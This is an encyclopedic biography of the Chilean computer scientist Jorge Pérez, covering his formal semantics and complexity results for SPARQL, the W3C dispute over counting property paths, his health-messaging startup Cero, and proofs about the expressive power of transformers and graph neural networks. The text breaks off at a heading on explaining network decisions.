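# Jorge Pérez: from database theory to machine learning theory at the University of Chile

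## Education, university posts and the move to a company

Jorge Adrián Pérez Rojas is a Chilean computer scientist who has worked on the theory of databases and, later, on the theory of neural networks. In 2006 he and two colleagues gave a mathematical definition to the core of SPARQL, the standard language for querying RDF data. RDF is a web data format that stores facts as triples of subject, property and value, which together form a graph. Researchers read the SPARQL work because it replaced an ambiguous English description with exact rules. From 2019 he published proofs about what neural networks can compute and how hard it is to explain their decisions. The proofs about computation cover the transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models. These later papers matter for a similar reason, as they offer proofs about systems that most people study by experiment.

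Pérez taught at the University of Chile for more than ten years and then moved to Cero, a health-communication company he co-founded. He is easy to confuse in library catalogues with Jorge A. Pérez, a computer scientist at the University of Groningen who works on concurrency theory.

### Studies and university posts

Pérez earned a degree in computing engineering, a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile in Santiago. His entry in the researcher directory of ANID, Chile's national research agency, *Jorge Adrián Pérez Rojas*, lists the engineering degree under 2004 and the doctorate under 2011.

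During those years he also had a tie to the University of Talca, south of Santiago. *Semantics and Complexity of SPARQL* (Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez, 2006) gives it as his affiliation. That November he e-mailed the W3C, the body that sets web standards, from a Catholic University address, but linked to a copy of the paper on his Talca web page (Pérez, 2006). Neither document gives a job title, and the ANID profile omits Talca, so his role there is unclear.

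In 2009 Pérez won a Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship. He was the first Chilean to do so, according to *Jorge Pérez*, an undated biography from Khipu, the organisers of a Latin American meeting on artificial intelligence. *Reconocimientos a académicos y estudiantes*, a page from the University of Chile department he later joined, describes the fellowship as the most important prize Microsoft Research gives to doctoral students.

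Pérez wrote his thesis, "Schema Mapping Management in Data Exchange Systems", under the database theorist Marcelo Arenas, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Jorge Perez*. A schema mapping is a set of rules specifying how data organised in one way corresponds to data organised in another. For example, the column "name" in one client table may correspond to the column "client" in a merged one. An expert has to write such rules by hand, which takes considerable work, and "management" in the title refers to reusing them. One question is whether a program can work out the rules from source A to source C, given those from A to B and from B to C. As a doctoral student, Pérez explained the subject to general readers in the article *Sistemas de intercambio de información manejo de metadatos*, where he noted that Microsoft and IBM were already investing in tools built on some of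 these ideas.

He joined the University of Chile's Department of Computer Science in 2011. That June he, Arenas and Juan Reutter presented *Data Exchange Beyond Complete Data*, on moving data between databases when the source data is incomplete. It won the best-paper award at PODS, a leading conference on database theory (Universidad de Chile, *Publications of Jorge Pérez by year*). In 2012 Pérez received the Ramón Salas Edwards award from Chile's Institute of Engineers for the same work. The department's list of honours includes one earlier winner, Ricardo Baeza-Yates in 1994. The SPARQL paper won a ten-year award in 2016.

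The date of Pérez's promotion to associate professor is less certain. ANID's profile lists him as both assistant professor and associate professor from 2011 to the present, and both entries cannot be right. He was an associate professor by the time he published *La revolución de las redes neuronales artificiales*, an article on the 2018 Turing Award, which went to three pioneers of neural networks in March 2019. The article's author note lists best-paper prizes at five international conferences and gives his interests as data on the web, the theory of deep neural networks, the analysis of medical and political texts, and the teaching of computational thinking in schools. His list of publications changed at about the same time. Up to 2018 it is overwhelmingly database work, and the first entry for 2019 is a paper on neural networks.

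### IMFD and CENIA

While a professor, Pérez was also an associate researcher at the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD). Chile's Millennium Science Initiative funds the institute. The University of Chile and the Catholic University host it, and its researchers also come from four other universities. In *Instituto Milenio Fundamentos de los Datos*, Miranda described it as one of the first centres in Latin America where computer scientists and statisticians worked on data with political scientists and communication scholars. About a hundred academics and students attended its first workshop in August 2018.

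Three of the institute's five flagship projects were in Pérez's areas of research. One concerned standard query languages for graph databases, which store data as nodes and connections; Pérez had analysed one such language, GraphQL, with Olaf Hartig in 2017 and 2018. Another aimed to create a language that combined the algebra of databases with the linear algebra of data analysis, without queries requiring too much computation to answer. He published on that in 2019 and 2020. The third was on artificial intelligence "with explanation". Miranda wrote that deep networks work well, but that it is hard to say what lies behind any one of their conclusions. The other two projects dealt with social data from conflict-ridden districts and with disinformation.

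According to Khipu, Pérez also led IMFD's area for technology transfer (getting research into use outside the university). The biography gives no dates or projects for this role.

There is no comparable evidence that Pérez held a post at CENIA, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence. Neither the Khipu biography nor the ANID profile mentions one. He is connected to CENIA through software he helped write, a library called WEFE that is documented on OpenCENIA's *WEFE* pages. It measures social bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. *WEFE* (Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the library, lists the University of Chile, CENIA and IMFD as affiliations for his three co-authors, but only Cero for Pérez.

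### Cero

The company grew out of extracurricular activities at the university. Pérez and two doctoral students, Mauricio Quezada and Camilo Garrido, helped run training camps for programming contests and sessions of the Hour of Code, a campaign that introduces people to programming. Quezada and Garrido had won the national university programming competition in 2011 with Miguel Campusano. Neither wanted an academic career, and they met with Pérez to think of an alternative.

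Quezada recalled in *Cero* that the team had considered two ideas. One was a site for very short online courses on tasks such as adding up a column in Excel or calculating compound interest. The other was to run surveys over WhatsApp instead of by telephone. They chose the surveys, partly because all three disliked unexpected calls. They built a first version at weekends and tried it on some students, asking how their last class had gone. More than 80% answered, and the students did not seem to mind that a robot was writing to them. Quezada wrote that the team took this as a sign that they had found something, though they did not yet know what.

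The group applied unsuccessfully for a seed grant from Corfo, the Chilean state's development agency, but at the event they met Felipe Rodríguez, a dentist with small health businesses of his own. Rodríguez thought the survey tool could solve a problem he knew from practice, patients who miss their appointments. He gives a slightly different account on Product Hunt's *Cero* page, where the first users are high-school pupils at a summer school and more than 90% of them start a conversation. The two percentages may not conflict, since starting a conversation is different from completing a survey, but both come from founders recalling an informal trial. The trial shows that pupils will chat with a machine about a class, but not that a machine can get patients to keep appointments.

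Rodríguez found the first few customers, and then growth stopped. The business could not pay its founders. Quezada worked part-time, Rodríguez had another company, and Pérez was still a professor and worked on Cero only at weekends. In April or May 2021 Rodríguez applied to Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests in and coaches very young companies. It accepted Cero on the evening of the interview. The course lasted about three months, and Quezada said it taught the founders which problems to work on first.

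The product connects to a clinic's or hospital's appointment system and sends patients a WhatsApp message before a visit. Patients reply in their own words that they are coming, cannot come or would prefer another day. The software has to work out which they mean, whether they reply with text, voice messages, pictures or stickers. If someone cancels, it offers free slots and books the one the patient picks. If there is no reply, it sends another message. Cero also sends instructions on how to prepare for examinations and manages waiting lists. By 2023, Quezada wrote, a staff of fifteen was reaching more than 1.5 million patients a month in Chile, Mexico, Colombia and Ecuador.

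Only the company has given numbers for how much this reduces missed appointments. In an interview in *Reducing Patient Absenteeism Using Conversational AI* (Garduño, 2022), Rodríguez said absenteeism was 50 to 70% lower than with telephone calls, but he cited no study. His estimates of the problem also vary. He said in the interview that providers lose 25 to 35% of their capacity to absent patients, and on Product Hunt that patients miss almost half of all medical appointments in Latin America.

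The sources also disagree about when the company began. Khipu's biography describes Pérez as a professor "before founding" Cero, and Rodríguez told Garduño that Cero was born in the middle of the pandemic. Quezada, who was there from the start, gives 2017. So does Y Combinator's *Cero* page, which names Pérez, Quezada and Rodríguez as founders and omits Garrido. 2017 is the better date. Rodríguez may have been thinking of the hospital business, which grew during the pandemic, and the biography seems to present roles that overlapped for several years as consecutive.

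There is also no published date for Pérez's departure from the university, but other publications help narrow it down. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* (Sánchez, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2022) still listed his affiliation as the University of Chile in September 2022. Quezada's article, which appeared in the first half of 2023, refers to him as a professor "at that time". Pérez had sat on the editorial committee of the department's magazine, Bits de Ciencia, but his name is missing from the committee in *Innovación y emprendimiento* (2023), the issue that carried Quezada's article. He probably left between late 2022 and mid-2023, though it may have been somewhat earlier, because affiliations on papers can lag behind a change of job.

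A later paper, *Spanish Pre-trained BERT Model and Evaluation Data* (Cañete, Chaperon and colleagues, 2023), lists Pérez at the university and IMFD, but this is weak evidence that he was still there, because the language model it describes dates from 2020. ANID's profile still lists him as a full-time professor, but that is also weak evidence, because the profile includes no papers later than 2018. Khipu lists him as Cero's current Chief Product Officer.

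### Three questions about languages and networks

In the article he wrote as a student, Pérez already asked the three questions he would later ask about query languages and then about neural networks: what does it mean, what can it express, and how hard is it to compute? His example of undoing a schema mapping, which means sending migrated data back to their source, is a good introduction to all three.

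The computer scientist Ronald Fagin had proposed a definition of "undo" under which any mapping that loses data has no inverse. But nearly every practical mapping loses something, such as a column of cities that the new table has no room for, so almost none of them had an inverse. Arenas, Pérez and Cristian Riveros proposed instead that an inverse should recover as much of the original data as possible. Choices like this one belong to semantics. The semantics of a query language defines mathematically the answer that each query must return on each set of data.

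The next question is whether a given language can express the inverse. Suppose table A holds the pairs (Juan, Juan) and (Pedro, Diego), and table B holds the single name Alberto. The mapping copies A's pairs into a new table D and also adds Alberto to D as the pair (Alberto, Alberto). Two more tables record which doubled names came from A and which from B. Running the rules backwards would wrongly put (Alberto, Alberto) in A. A correct inverse copies a pair from D to A only if its two names differ, and takes the doubled names from the two record tables. Fagin and colleagues proved that inverses need this "differs from" condition, so a rule language that lacks it is too weak to express them. The expressive power of a language is the set of questions that can be written in it; for a type of neural network, it is the set of functions the network can compute.

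Then there is cost. For a common kind of mapping, Arenas, Pérez and Riveros found an algorithm that computes the inverse in quadratic time, where earlier ones took exponential time. With an input of size 50, a quadratic method needs on the order of 2,500 steps. A method whose work doubles with each added unit needs more than a quadrillion. Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, and it sorts yes-or-no problems into classes. Four of them matter for Pérez's work:

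- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Is there a driving route between two addresses shorter than 20 kilometres?
- NP contains those where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Can a hundred wedding guests sit at ten tables with no two enemies together? Finding a plan may take very long, but anyone can check one.
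- coNP is the mirror image: here a "no" has the quick proof. Is it true that every seating plan puts some pair of enemies together? A single peaceful plan refutes it, while confirming it may mean ruling out every plan there is.
- PSPACE limits memory in the way that P limits time, and lets the computation run as long as it likes. Can the first player in Reversi, on a board of any size, force a win whatever the opponent does? A program can follow one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but the number of lines is enormous.

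Every problem in P is also in both NP and coNP, and every problem in either of those is also in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that P is the smallest of the four classes, though nobody has proved it. A problem is "complete" for NP, coNP or PSPACE if it is among the hardest in that class, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. In 2006 Pérez and colleagues proved that checking a proposed answer to a SPARQL query is, in general, PSPACE-complete. In 2020 he was using the same classes to describe how hard it is to answer questions about why a neural network reached its decision.

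## Defining what a database query means

### RDF and SPARQL

Most databases keep their data in tables, inside one organisation. The W3C designed RDF for data that many people publish on the open web and that others may want to combine. RDF records each fact as a triple of subject, property and value, such as (Ana, worksAt, University). Real data uses web-style identifiers for Ana, "works at" and the university, so that two datasets can refer to the same thing. The triples form a graph in which each subject and value is a point, and each property is a labelled arrow between two points.

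A SPARQL query describes a piece of such a graph, using variables, which start with a question mark, for the parts left open. The pattern (?P, worksAt, University) matches every value of ?P that produces a triple in the data. Longer queries join many such patterns. *Querying Semantic Web Data with SPARQL* (Arenas and Pérez, 2015) gives two sample questions: who is the oldest Chilean-born person in Wikipedia, and which place gets the most rain in February?

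The W3C released a first public draft of SPARQL in 2004. Its working group explained the language in English and worked mostly from sample queries, each with its expected output. Each operator was easy to understand alone but not in combination with others, and people argued at length on the mailing list about cases the draft did not cover. The group also disagreed about whether to include UNION, which lets a query offer alternatives. Pérez and colleagues noted in 2006 that the group adopted it over an objection that this would "complicate implementation and discourage adoption".

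### Answers as partial assignments

Pérez, Marcelo Arenas of the Catholic University and Claudio Gutierrez of the University of Chile set out to replace the English with mathematics. They defined only how patterns match data, leaving aside the commands that sort or format results.

Their basic object is an assignment, which gives values to variables. It is partial, meaning that it may leave some variables in the query without a value. Two assignments are compatible if they agree on every variable they share. If they share none, they are always compatible. The answers to a single triple pattern are the assignments that fill in exactly its variables and turn it into a triple in the data. Larger patterns get their answers from the answers to their parts:

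- **P1 AND P2** takes every compatible pair, one assignment from each side, and merges the two.
- **P1 UNION P2** collects the assignments from both sides.
- **P1 OPTIONAL P2** merges compatible pairs as AND does, and also keeps each assignment from P1 that is compatible with nothing in P2.
- **P FILTER R** keeps the assignments in P that satisfy a condition R, such as "?E has a value".

In symbols, with ⟦P⟧ for the set of answers to P and ⋈ for the merging of compatible pairs, the rule for OPTIONAL is:

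⟦P1 OPTIONAL P2⟧ = (⟦P1⟧ ⋈ ⟦P2⟧) ∪ {μ ∈ ⟦P1⟧ : μ is compatible with no assignment in ⟦P2⟧}

Suppose that Ana and Ben work at a university and only Ana has an email address. The data consist of three triples: (Ana, worksAt, University), (Ben, worksAt, University) and (Ana, email, ana@example.org). The query is (?P, worksAt, University) OPTIONAL (?P, email, ?E). The first part has two answers, ?P = Ana and ?P = Ben. The second has one, in which ?P is Ana and ?E is her address. Ana's two assignments agree on ?P, so they merge. Ben's is compatible with nothing on the right, so it stays as it is:

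| ?P | ?E |
|---|---|
| Ana | ana@example.org |
| Ben | |

With AND in place of OPTIONAL, the query would leave out Ben. That would be a poor result on the web, where any one source is likely to contain only part of the facts. With OPTIONAL, a FILTER that keeps only rows without a value for ?E would return only Ben, so the same operators can also be used to find people with no address.

The definition also specifies how brackets affect a query's result. Suppose Ben is a staff member with a web page but no email address. A query for staff names, with email and web page as separate options, returns Ben's name and web page. If the web page option is nested inside the email option, the query returns only his name, because the web page is included only when there is an email. A description in English can easily obscure this difference.

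### The cost of OPTIONAL

To measure difficulty, Pérez and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question: given some data, a pattern and one assignment, is the assignment among the answers? The journal version of 2009 has these results:

| Operators in the pattern | Difficulty of checking one answer |
|---|---|
| AND, FILTER | Time proportional to query size times data size |
| AND, FILTER, UNION | NP-complete |
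| AND, FILTER, OPTIONAL | PSPACE-complete |
| AND, UNION, OPTIONAL | PSPACE-complete |
| All four | PSPACE-complete |
| All four, in "well-designed" patterns | coNP-complete |

For UNION, they translated logic puzzles into queries. The task in such a puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement like "x is true or y is false". Each clause becomes a UNION with one branch for every way to satisfy it, AND joins the clauses, and a FILTER removes any combination that makes a variable both true and false. A fast method for these queries would therefore also solve the puzzles quickly. Checking is quick again if UNION appears only at the outermost level and there is no OPTIONAL, but rewriting a query into that form can make it exponentially longer.

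OPTIONAL is harder because a blank is correct only if there is no match anywhere in the data. To leave Ben's email field empty, a program has to rule out every possible address for him. If the optional part contains another optional part, whether something counts as a match there also depends on the absence of other matches. Each further level adds another switch between checking that a match exists and checking that none does, much like the alternating moves in Reversi.

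In 2006 the three researchers attributed the difficulty to the combination of UNION and OPTIONAL. By 2009 they had shown that OPTIONAL is just as hard without UNION, as long as the query can use FILTER. Others later proved that AND and OPTIONAL are enough to make it this hard, according to *The Challenge of Optional Matching in SPARQL*. The 2009 version also corrected a mistake that Michael Schmidt had found. The 2006 paper had treated "staff, with an email or a phone number if available" as equivalent to "staff with an email if available, or staff with a phone number if available". In the example, the second query returns an extra row for Ana with both fields blank, because she has no phone number.

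These results apply when both the query and the data can grow. For any fixed query, the memory needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the data. The difficulty comes from long, deeply nested queries, so it does not arise for a short query over a huge dataset.

The well-designed patterns rule out a particular use of variables. Suppose Carl works at a hospital, and someone writes:

(?P, worksAt, University) OPTIONAL ((?Q, worksAt, Hospital) OPTIONAL (?P, email, ?E))

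Without the email part, the query returns Carl as ?Q for both Ana and Ben. With it, Ana's result has Carl and her address, but Ben's no longer has Carl, so asking for extra information has removed information. This happens because the inner brackets are evaluated first, and their only match ties Carl to Ana, which makes it incompatible with Ben.

The trouble is that ?P occurs in the email pattern and at the start of the query, but not in the hospital pattern between them. In a well-designed pattern, any variable that occurs both in an optional part and outside that OPTIONAL expression must also occur in the part being extended, and a FILTER may use only variables from its own pattern. A program can check whether a pattern is well designed in time proportional to the square of the query's length.

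Pérez and colleagues proved that in well-designed patterns, optional parts can only add information. For these patterns, the complexity of checking an answer drops to coNP-complete, roughly because one larger match is enough to show that an answer leaves out too much. The restriction also makes it safe to reorder parts of a query to speed it up, which OPTIONAL otherwise makes difficult.

### Influence on the standard

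In October 2006 the three wrote a follow-up report, *Semantics of SPARQL* (Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez, 2006), as feedback to the W3C's working group. It extended the definition to cover duplicate answers, which practical query languages usually keep. The W3C published the standard in January 2008 as *SPARQL Query Language for RDF* (Prud'hommeaux and Seaborne, 2008).

Pérez and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the standard's formal semantics builds on their work, and that its treatment of duplicates started from the report on duplicates. Cover Pages, an online reference on markup technologies, gives their account some outside support by naming Pérez first among the people it credits alongside the members of the working group.

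The standard changed parts of the definition. Besides keeping duplicates, it has a third truth value, "error", for conditions on missing values. If a query asks for staff whose email is not ana@example.org, the 2009 definition keeps Ben, who has no email, while the standard drops him. The standard also lets a FILTER directly inside an optional part refer to variables outside that part. Renzo Angles and Gutierrez showed in 2008 that this rule does not change which questions the language can express.

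The Semantic Web Science Association gave the original paper its Ten-Year Award, which goes to the work with the most impact from the association's conference a decade earlier.

### Counting paths

The 2008 version of SPARQL could not follow a chain of unknown length, such as friends of friends of friends and so on. The W3C added property paths in version 1.1, which are expressions that describe a route through the graph. The path *knows/knows* means two steps, *knows|worksWith* means one step of either kind, and *knows\** means any number of steps, including none.

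Under the draft rules, a query could return the same answer once for each route that led to it. Pérez (2010) objected to this when he wrote to the working group in October 2010. He described a chain of points in which two parallel arrows join each point to the next. A chain of n steps has 2n triples but 2ⁿ routes from end to end. With 40 steps, 80 triples would give more than a trillion copies of one answer. He suggested returning each answer once if at least one route exists. The group replied, in W3C's *CommentResponse:JP-1*, that it wanted to leave possibilities open for future work. In July 2011 it decided to keep its design.

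Arenas, Conca and Pérez (2012) returned to the problem with experiments and proofs in *Counting Beyond a Yottabyte*. The draft handled loops by never revisiting a point already on the current route, which kept the number of routes finite, but that number could still be large. Suppose Ana, Ben and two other people all know each other. There is one direct route from Ana to Ben, two routes through one other person and two through both others, so the query "is there a chain from Ana to Ben?" returns five identical answers.

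They ran this query on four SPARQL systems with larger groups. For eight people there were 1,957 answers, and for twelve there were 9,864,101, which the fastest system took almost 24 minutes to produce. No system finished within an hour on the file for thirteen people, which held 156 triples and took up 970 bytes.

Nesting one star inside another produces far more answers. Logically, *(knows\*)\** means the same as *knows\**, but under the draft each step of the outer path could follow any of the inner routes. With four people, the direct route gives 5 answers, the two routes of two steps give 5² each, and the two of three steps give 5³ each, for a total of 305. With eight people, the total exceeds 79 × 10²⁴. At one byte per answer, the output would fill 79 yottabytes, while one estimate put all the world's digital storage in 2011 at less than one yottabyte.

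The same thing happened with real data. The team collected web profiles in which people list who they know, starting from the researcher Axel Polleres, and asked for everyone in his network. With 52 nodes in the graph, one system returned 8.5 million answers in a 587-megabyte file, and the others timed out. With 54 nodes, still a very small graph, all four systems timed out. The team had kept only the part of the network where everyone can reach everyone else, which makes large counts more likely.

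Any system that followed the draft had to produce all those copies, so better software could not have fixed this. Arenas and colleagues proved that counting the routes is intractable even for a fixed query as simple as *knows\**. This problem is among the hardest in #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP. If the query can grow too, the number of answers can grow doubly exponentially, which puts the problem outside #P. Katja Losemann and Wim Martens reached similar results independently.

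The team proposed the same remedy as in 2010, which was to check only whether a route exists. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph times the length of the path expression. Two older systems that worked this way answered the 54-node query in 0.33 and 1.38 seconds. SPARQL's existing DISTINCT keyword removes duplicates, and the team proved that both approaches return the same answers when it is used. However, it did not make the four systems significantly faster, and it removes duplicates from other parts of a query that users may want to keep. The team therefore proposed checking for existence by default, with a special keyword for users who wanted to count paths.

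The paper won the best-paper award at the 2012 World Wide Web conference, according to the Universidad de Chile list of publications. Four days before the conference opened, Feigenbaum (2012) announced on behalf of the working group that it had changed the design. The operators for repeated or optional steps (\*, + and ?) would no longer count routes, but those for sequences and alternatives (/ and |) still would. The group also removed the notation for a specific number of repetitions, saying it had too little experience of how such repetitions should be counted. W3C (2012) drafted a blog post that presented the change as evidence that its process worked.

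In his reply, Pérez (2012) accepted that the proofs of inefficiency no longer applied, but called the mixture of counting and non-counting operators "a design mistake" that users would struggle to understand. Earlier that month, he had told Feigenbaum that counting was "an accident" that arose when the group defined paths by translating them into older SPARQL operators (Pérez, 2012).

The group had a good reason to keep counting duplicates in some cases. If an order contains two items at $5 each, a query that adds up *hasItem/price* should give $10, but it gives $5 if the duplicate price disappears. Pérez proposed using one symbol for abbreviating an ordinary query and another for following a path. His 2010 message had already shown why mixing the two is awkward. If two arrows, p and r, join the same two points, *p|r* returns two answers and *(p|r)+* returns one, although both describe the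 same single step. He had reported this as an error in the draft, but the new design made it the intended behavior.

The revised paths became part of the standard on 21 March 2013, with *SPARQL 1.1 Query Language* (Harris and Seaborne, 2013). Its successor, *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2025), was still a Working Draft when the W3C published it in January 2025, and it keeps optional parts, alternatives and property paths. Version 1.1 took fourteen months to go from last-call draft, in January 2012, to finished standard, so it was probably still the current standard for at least part of 2026.

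### Navigation, data exchange and GraphQL

Pérez, Arenas and Gutierrez had designed their own path language before the dispute. In *nSPARQL* (2010) they introduced nested regular expressions, which can test an arrow's label before following the arrow. Suppose the data record that Messi plays in Barcelona and that "plays in" is a special case of "works in". A search for "works in" finds nothing unless a program first adds the implied triples to the data. A nested expression can follow any arrow whose label leads to "works in" along a second path, so it reaches Barcelona. They proved that such expressions can answer queries that depend on RDF's standard vocabulary for classes and properties without adding the implied triples to the graph.

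Pérez's main result about inverses of schema mappings is that every mapping made of ordinary copying rules has one, even if the mapping loses data. This holds under the definition of an inverse that he proposed with Arenas and Riveros.

The prize-winning 2011 paper with Arenas and Juan Reutter dealt with gaps in the source data. Suppose a company's records show that Ana has a manager but not who, and a rule copies everyone who manages themselves into a new table. Ana belongs in the new table only if she is her own manager. A table with blanks cannot express this, but a table that attaches the condition "if the manager is Ana" to her row can. The three proved that tables with such conditions, built from equalities joined by "and" and "or", can always represent the result of applying ordinary copying rules to incomplete data.

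Pérez later worked with Olaf Hartig to define the meaning of GraphQL queries formally, as he had done for SPARQL. Facebook had created GraphQL so that apps could request data from a server, but its specification described the meaning of queries only informally. *Semantics and Complexity of GraphQL* (Hartig and Pérez, 2018) also dealt with another case of answers that can grow extremely large. If Ana and two other people are all friends with each other, the response to a request for Ana's friends, their friends and so on doubles in size at each level, and thirty levels produce more than a billion entries. Hartig and Pérez proved that a server can compute the exact size of a response in polynomial time without producing it, so it can refuse a request whose response would be too large.

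## What neural networks can compute and how hard they are to explain

### A query language for matrices

LARA, a small language by Dylan Hutchison, Bill Howe and Dan Suciu, connects Pérez's work on query languages with his work on neural networks. Data analysis usually needs database operations to select and join records, and linear algebra to run a model on the resulting matrices. LARA supports both. Pérez and three colleagues studied what it can express, first in a 2019 workshop paper and then more fully in *On the Expressiveness of Lara* (Barceló, Higuera and colleagues, 2019).

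LARA represents all data as tables whose columns are either keys or values. A matrix, for example, becomes a table whose keys are the row and column numbers and whose value is the entry. The language has three operations. Join merges rows that agree on their shared keys, the same condition SPARQL places on compatible assignments. Union groups rows by shared keys and combines their values, for instance by adding them. Extension applies a function to each row. These operations can express softmax, a standard step in neural networks that turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. An extension replaces each score x by eˣ, a form of union adds up the results, and a join divides each result by the total. Scores of 0 and 1 become shares of about 0.27 and 0.73.

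Barceló and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, LARA is exactly as expressive as first-order logic with aggregation. First-order logic builds statements from "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", and aggregation adds sums, averages and counts. Together they are close to the non-recursive part of SQL, the usual language for querying tables. Known results about this logic therefore applied to LARA too.

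It follows, for example, that versions of LARA that can only test whether two keys are equal cannot express convolution, which replaces each entry of a matrix with a weighted sum of the entries around it. In these versions, shuffling the row numbers only shuffles the answer, but convolution depends on which rows are next to each other. If the keys are ordered, a single LARA expression can compute convolution for any choice of weights, whereas LARA's inventors had needed a different expression for each choice. LARA also cannot express matrix inversion without an order. The team believed this was still true with an order but could not prove it.

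### Simulating any program with a transformer

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that transformers are Turing-complete. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021) gave the full construction in *Attention is Turing Complete*. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, are Turing-complete. Transformers have no such memory, so their Turing-completeness needed a different proof.

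The proof shows how to build a transformer that imitates any given Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step, a fixed table of rules uses the machine's current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left or right.

Attention has to replace the tape. In a transformer, each position in a sequence has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The network compares a query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights s₁, …, sₙ that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values:

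a = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

The proof uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the best-scoring position and splits it equally if there is a tie.

The transformer has an encoder, which holds the input, and a decoder, which produces one output vector for each step of the machine. Each vector records the machine's state, the symbol under the head and the last move. Suppose the machine has taken these three steps:

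| Step | Cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | right |
| 1 | 1 | B | right |
| 2 | 2 | C | left |

To continue, the decoder needs to know which symbol the head will read at step 3. It works this out in three layers:

1. The first layer applies the rule table to each recorded state and symbol, which gives the next state, the symbol written and the move. While the machine is still reading its input, this layer also fetches the next input symbol from the encoder.
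2. The second layer finds the head's position. It gives every step the same score, so attention returns the average move. Counting right as +1 and left as −1, the average here is 1/3, and over three steps that puts the head at cell 1.
3. The third layer retrieves the most recent step at which the head was at cell 1. That was step 1, when the machine wrote B, so B is the symbol it reads next. If the head has never visited the cell, the symbol is a blank.

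The network thus keeps a log of the machine's actions instead of storing the tape, and recovers a cell's contents from the log when it needs them. One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough for any machine. Each vector has 2Q + 4S + 11 numbers for a machine with Q states and S symbols, or 47 for 10 states and 4 symbols.

The 2019 paper also proved that the Neural GPU, a network that repeatedly updates a grid of cells from their neighbours, is Turing-complete. This no longer holds if the grid wraps around at the edges, because the network then cannot determine whether a repeating sequence has even or odd length.

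Turing-completeness guarantees that suitable weights exist for every program, but not that training will find them. Pérez and colleagues cited evidence that ordinary transformers struggle with inputs longer than those they were trained on.

### Finite precision and intermediate steps

One objection is that the proof allows numbers with any number of digits, while real computers store only a fixed number of digits. The network tells positions apart by adding the numbers n, 1/n and 1/n² to the vector at position n, and longer computations need more digits to keep these distinct.

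Pérez and colleagues proved that the transformer in this design is not Turing-complete with fixed precision. Without position numbers, its output depends only on the proportions of the symbols in the input. It cannot distinguish *aabb* from *aaabbb*, so it cannot tell whether the number of *a*'s is even. Fixed-precision position numbers can take only finitely many values, so adding them is like using a larger alphabet, and the same kind of limit applies.

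The proof also departs from practice by using hard attention. Most transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight, so a symbol retrieved from the log would be mixed with others. The proof also allows only functions that turn fractions into fractions, which excludes softmax. Pérez and colleagues left open whether their result would hold for a limited-precision version of softmax.

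However, the precision the proof needs grows slowly. The 2021 paper showed that to simulate a computation of T steps, the transformer needs about log₂ T bits of precision and at most T output vectors. A million steps take about 20 bits and a billion about 30. The number of outputs grows faster because the network has to write out every step of the computation.

Later work confirmed how much those steps matter. Language models often write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers whose precision grows logarithmically with input length. They proved that, under some assumptions about the design, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P if they can write a polynomial number of intermediate steps. Without these steps, they are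 limited to a class of problems that most researchers believe is much smaller.

Qian Li and Yuyi Wang removed the need for growing precision in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of bits can simulate any Turing machine, provided that its context window grows with the memory the computation needs. This is compatible with the earlier negative result, which applies to transformers that receive the order of the input only through position numbers. The objection is right about the 2019 construction, but finite precision alone does not rule out general computation. A real model still has a limited context window, so it can only run computations that fit within it.

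### Properties a graph neural network can recognise

A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, such as an encoding of a person's job. In each layer, every node collects the numbers of its neighbours and combines them with its own. After the last layer, the network can classify each node as, say, true or false.

Earlier research had established which nodes such networks can tell apart. For example, a network cannot distinguish a graph of six people in a ring from one of two separate triangles if it has no other information about the people. Every person has two neighbours who look the same, so the network gives them all the same numbers. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2020), by Barceló, Kostylev, Pérez and colleagues, studied whether a single network can recognise a given property correctly in every graph, which is a different problem from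 telling two given nodes apart.

They compared the networks with logic, as Pérez had done with query languages. Among the properties that first-order logic can express, the standard network captures exactly those that graded modal logic can express. Graded modal logic describes a node, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, including how many neighbours have a given property. An example is "Ana is a teacher with at least two friends who each know a doctor."

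A graph neural network that passes information only between connected nodes cannot determine at Ana's node whether "Ana is a teacher, and there is a doctor somewhere in the graph" is true. Suppose Ana is a teacher with no connections, and the graph has no doctors. Adding an unconnected doctor makes the statement true, but no information about the doctor can reach Ana's node. More layers do not help, since each layer carries information only one step further.

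A global readout solves this by also giving each node a summary of all the nodes in the graph. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with even a single readout can capture every property expressible in FOC2, a version of first-order logic with counting and only two variables. In their experiments on artificial data that required FOC2, standard networks had trouble fitting the data, while networks with readouts fit it and also worked on graphs of sizes not included in training. The team also presented the results to database researchers in *The expressive power of graph Neural Networks as a query language* (2020).

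They left open whether networks with readouts can express any first-order properties beyond FOC2. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) settled the question in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proving that the networks are strictly more expressive than FOC2 (also called C2). *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026) still calls the 2020 theorem the central result in the area.

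### How hard it is to explain a decision

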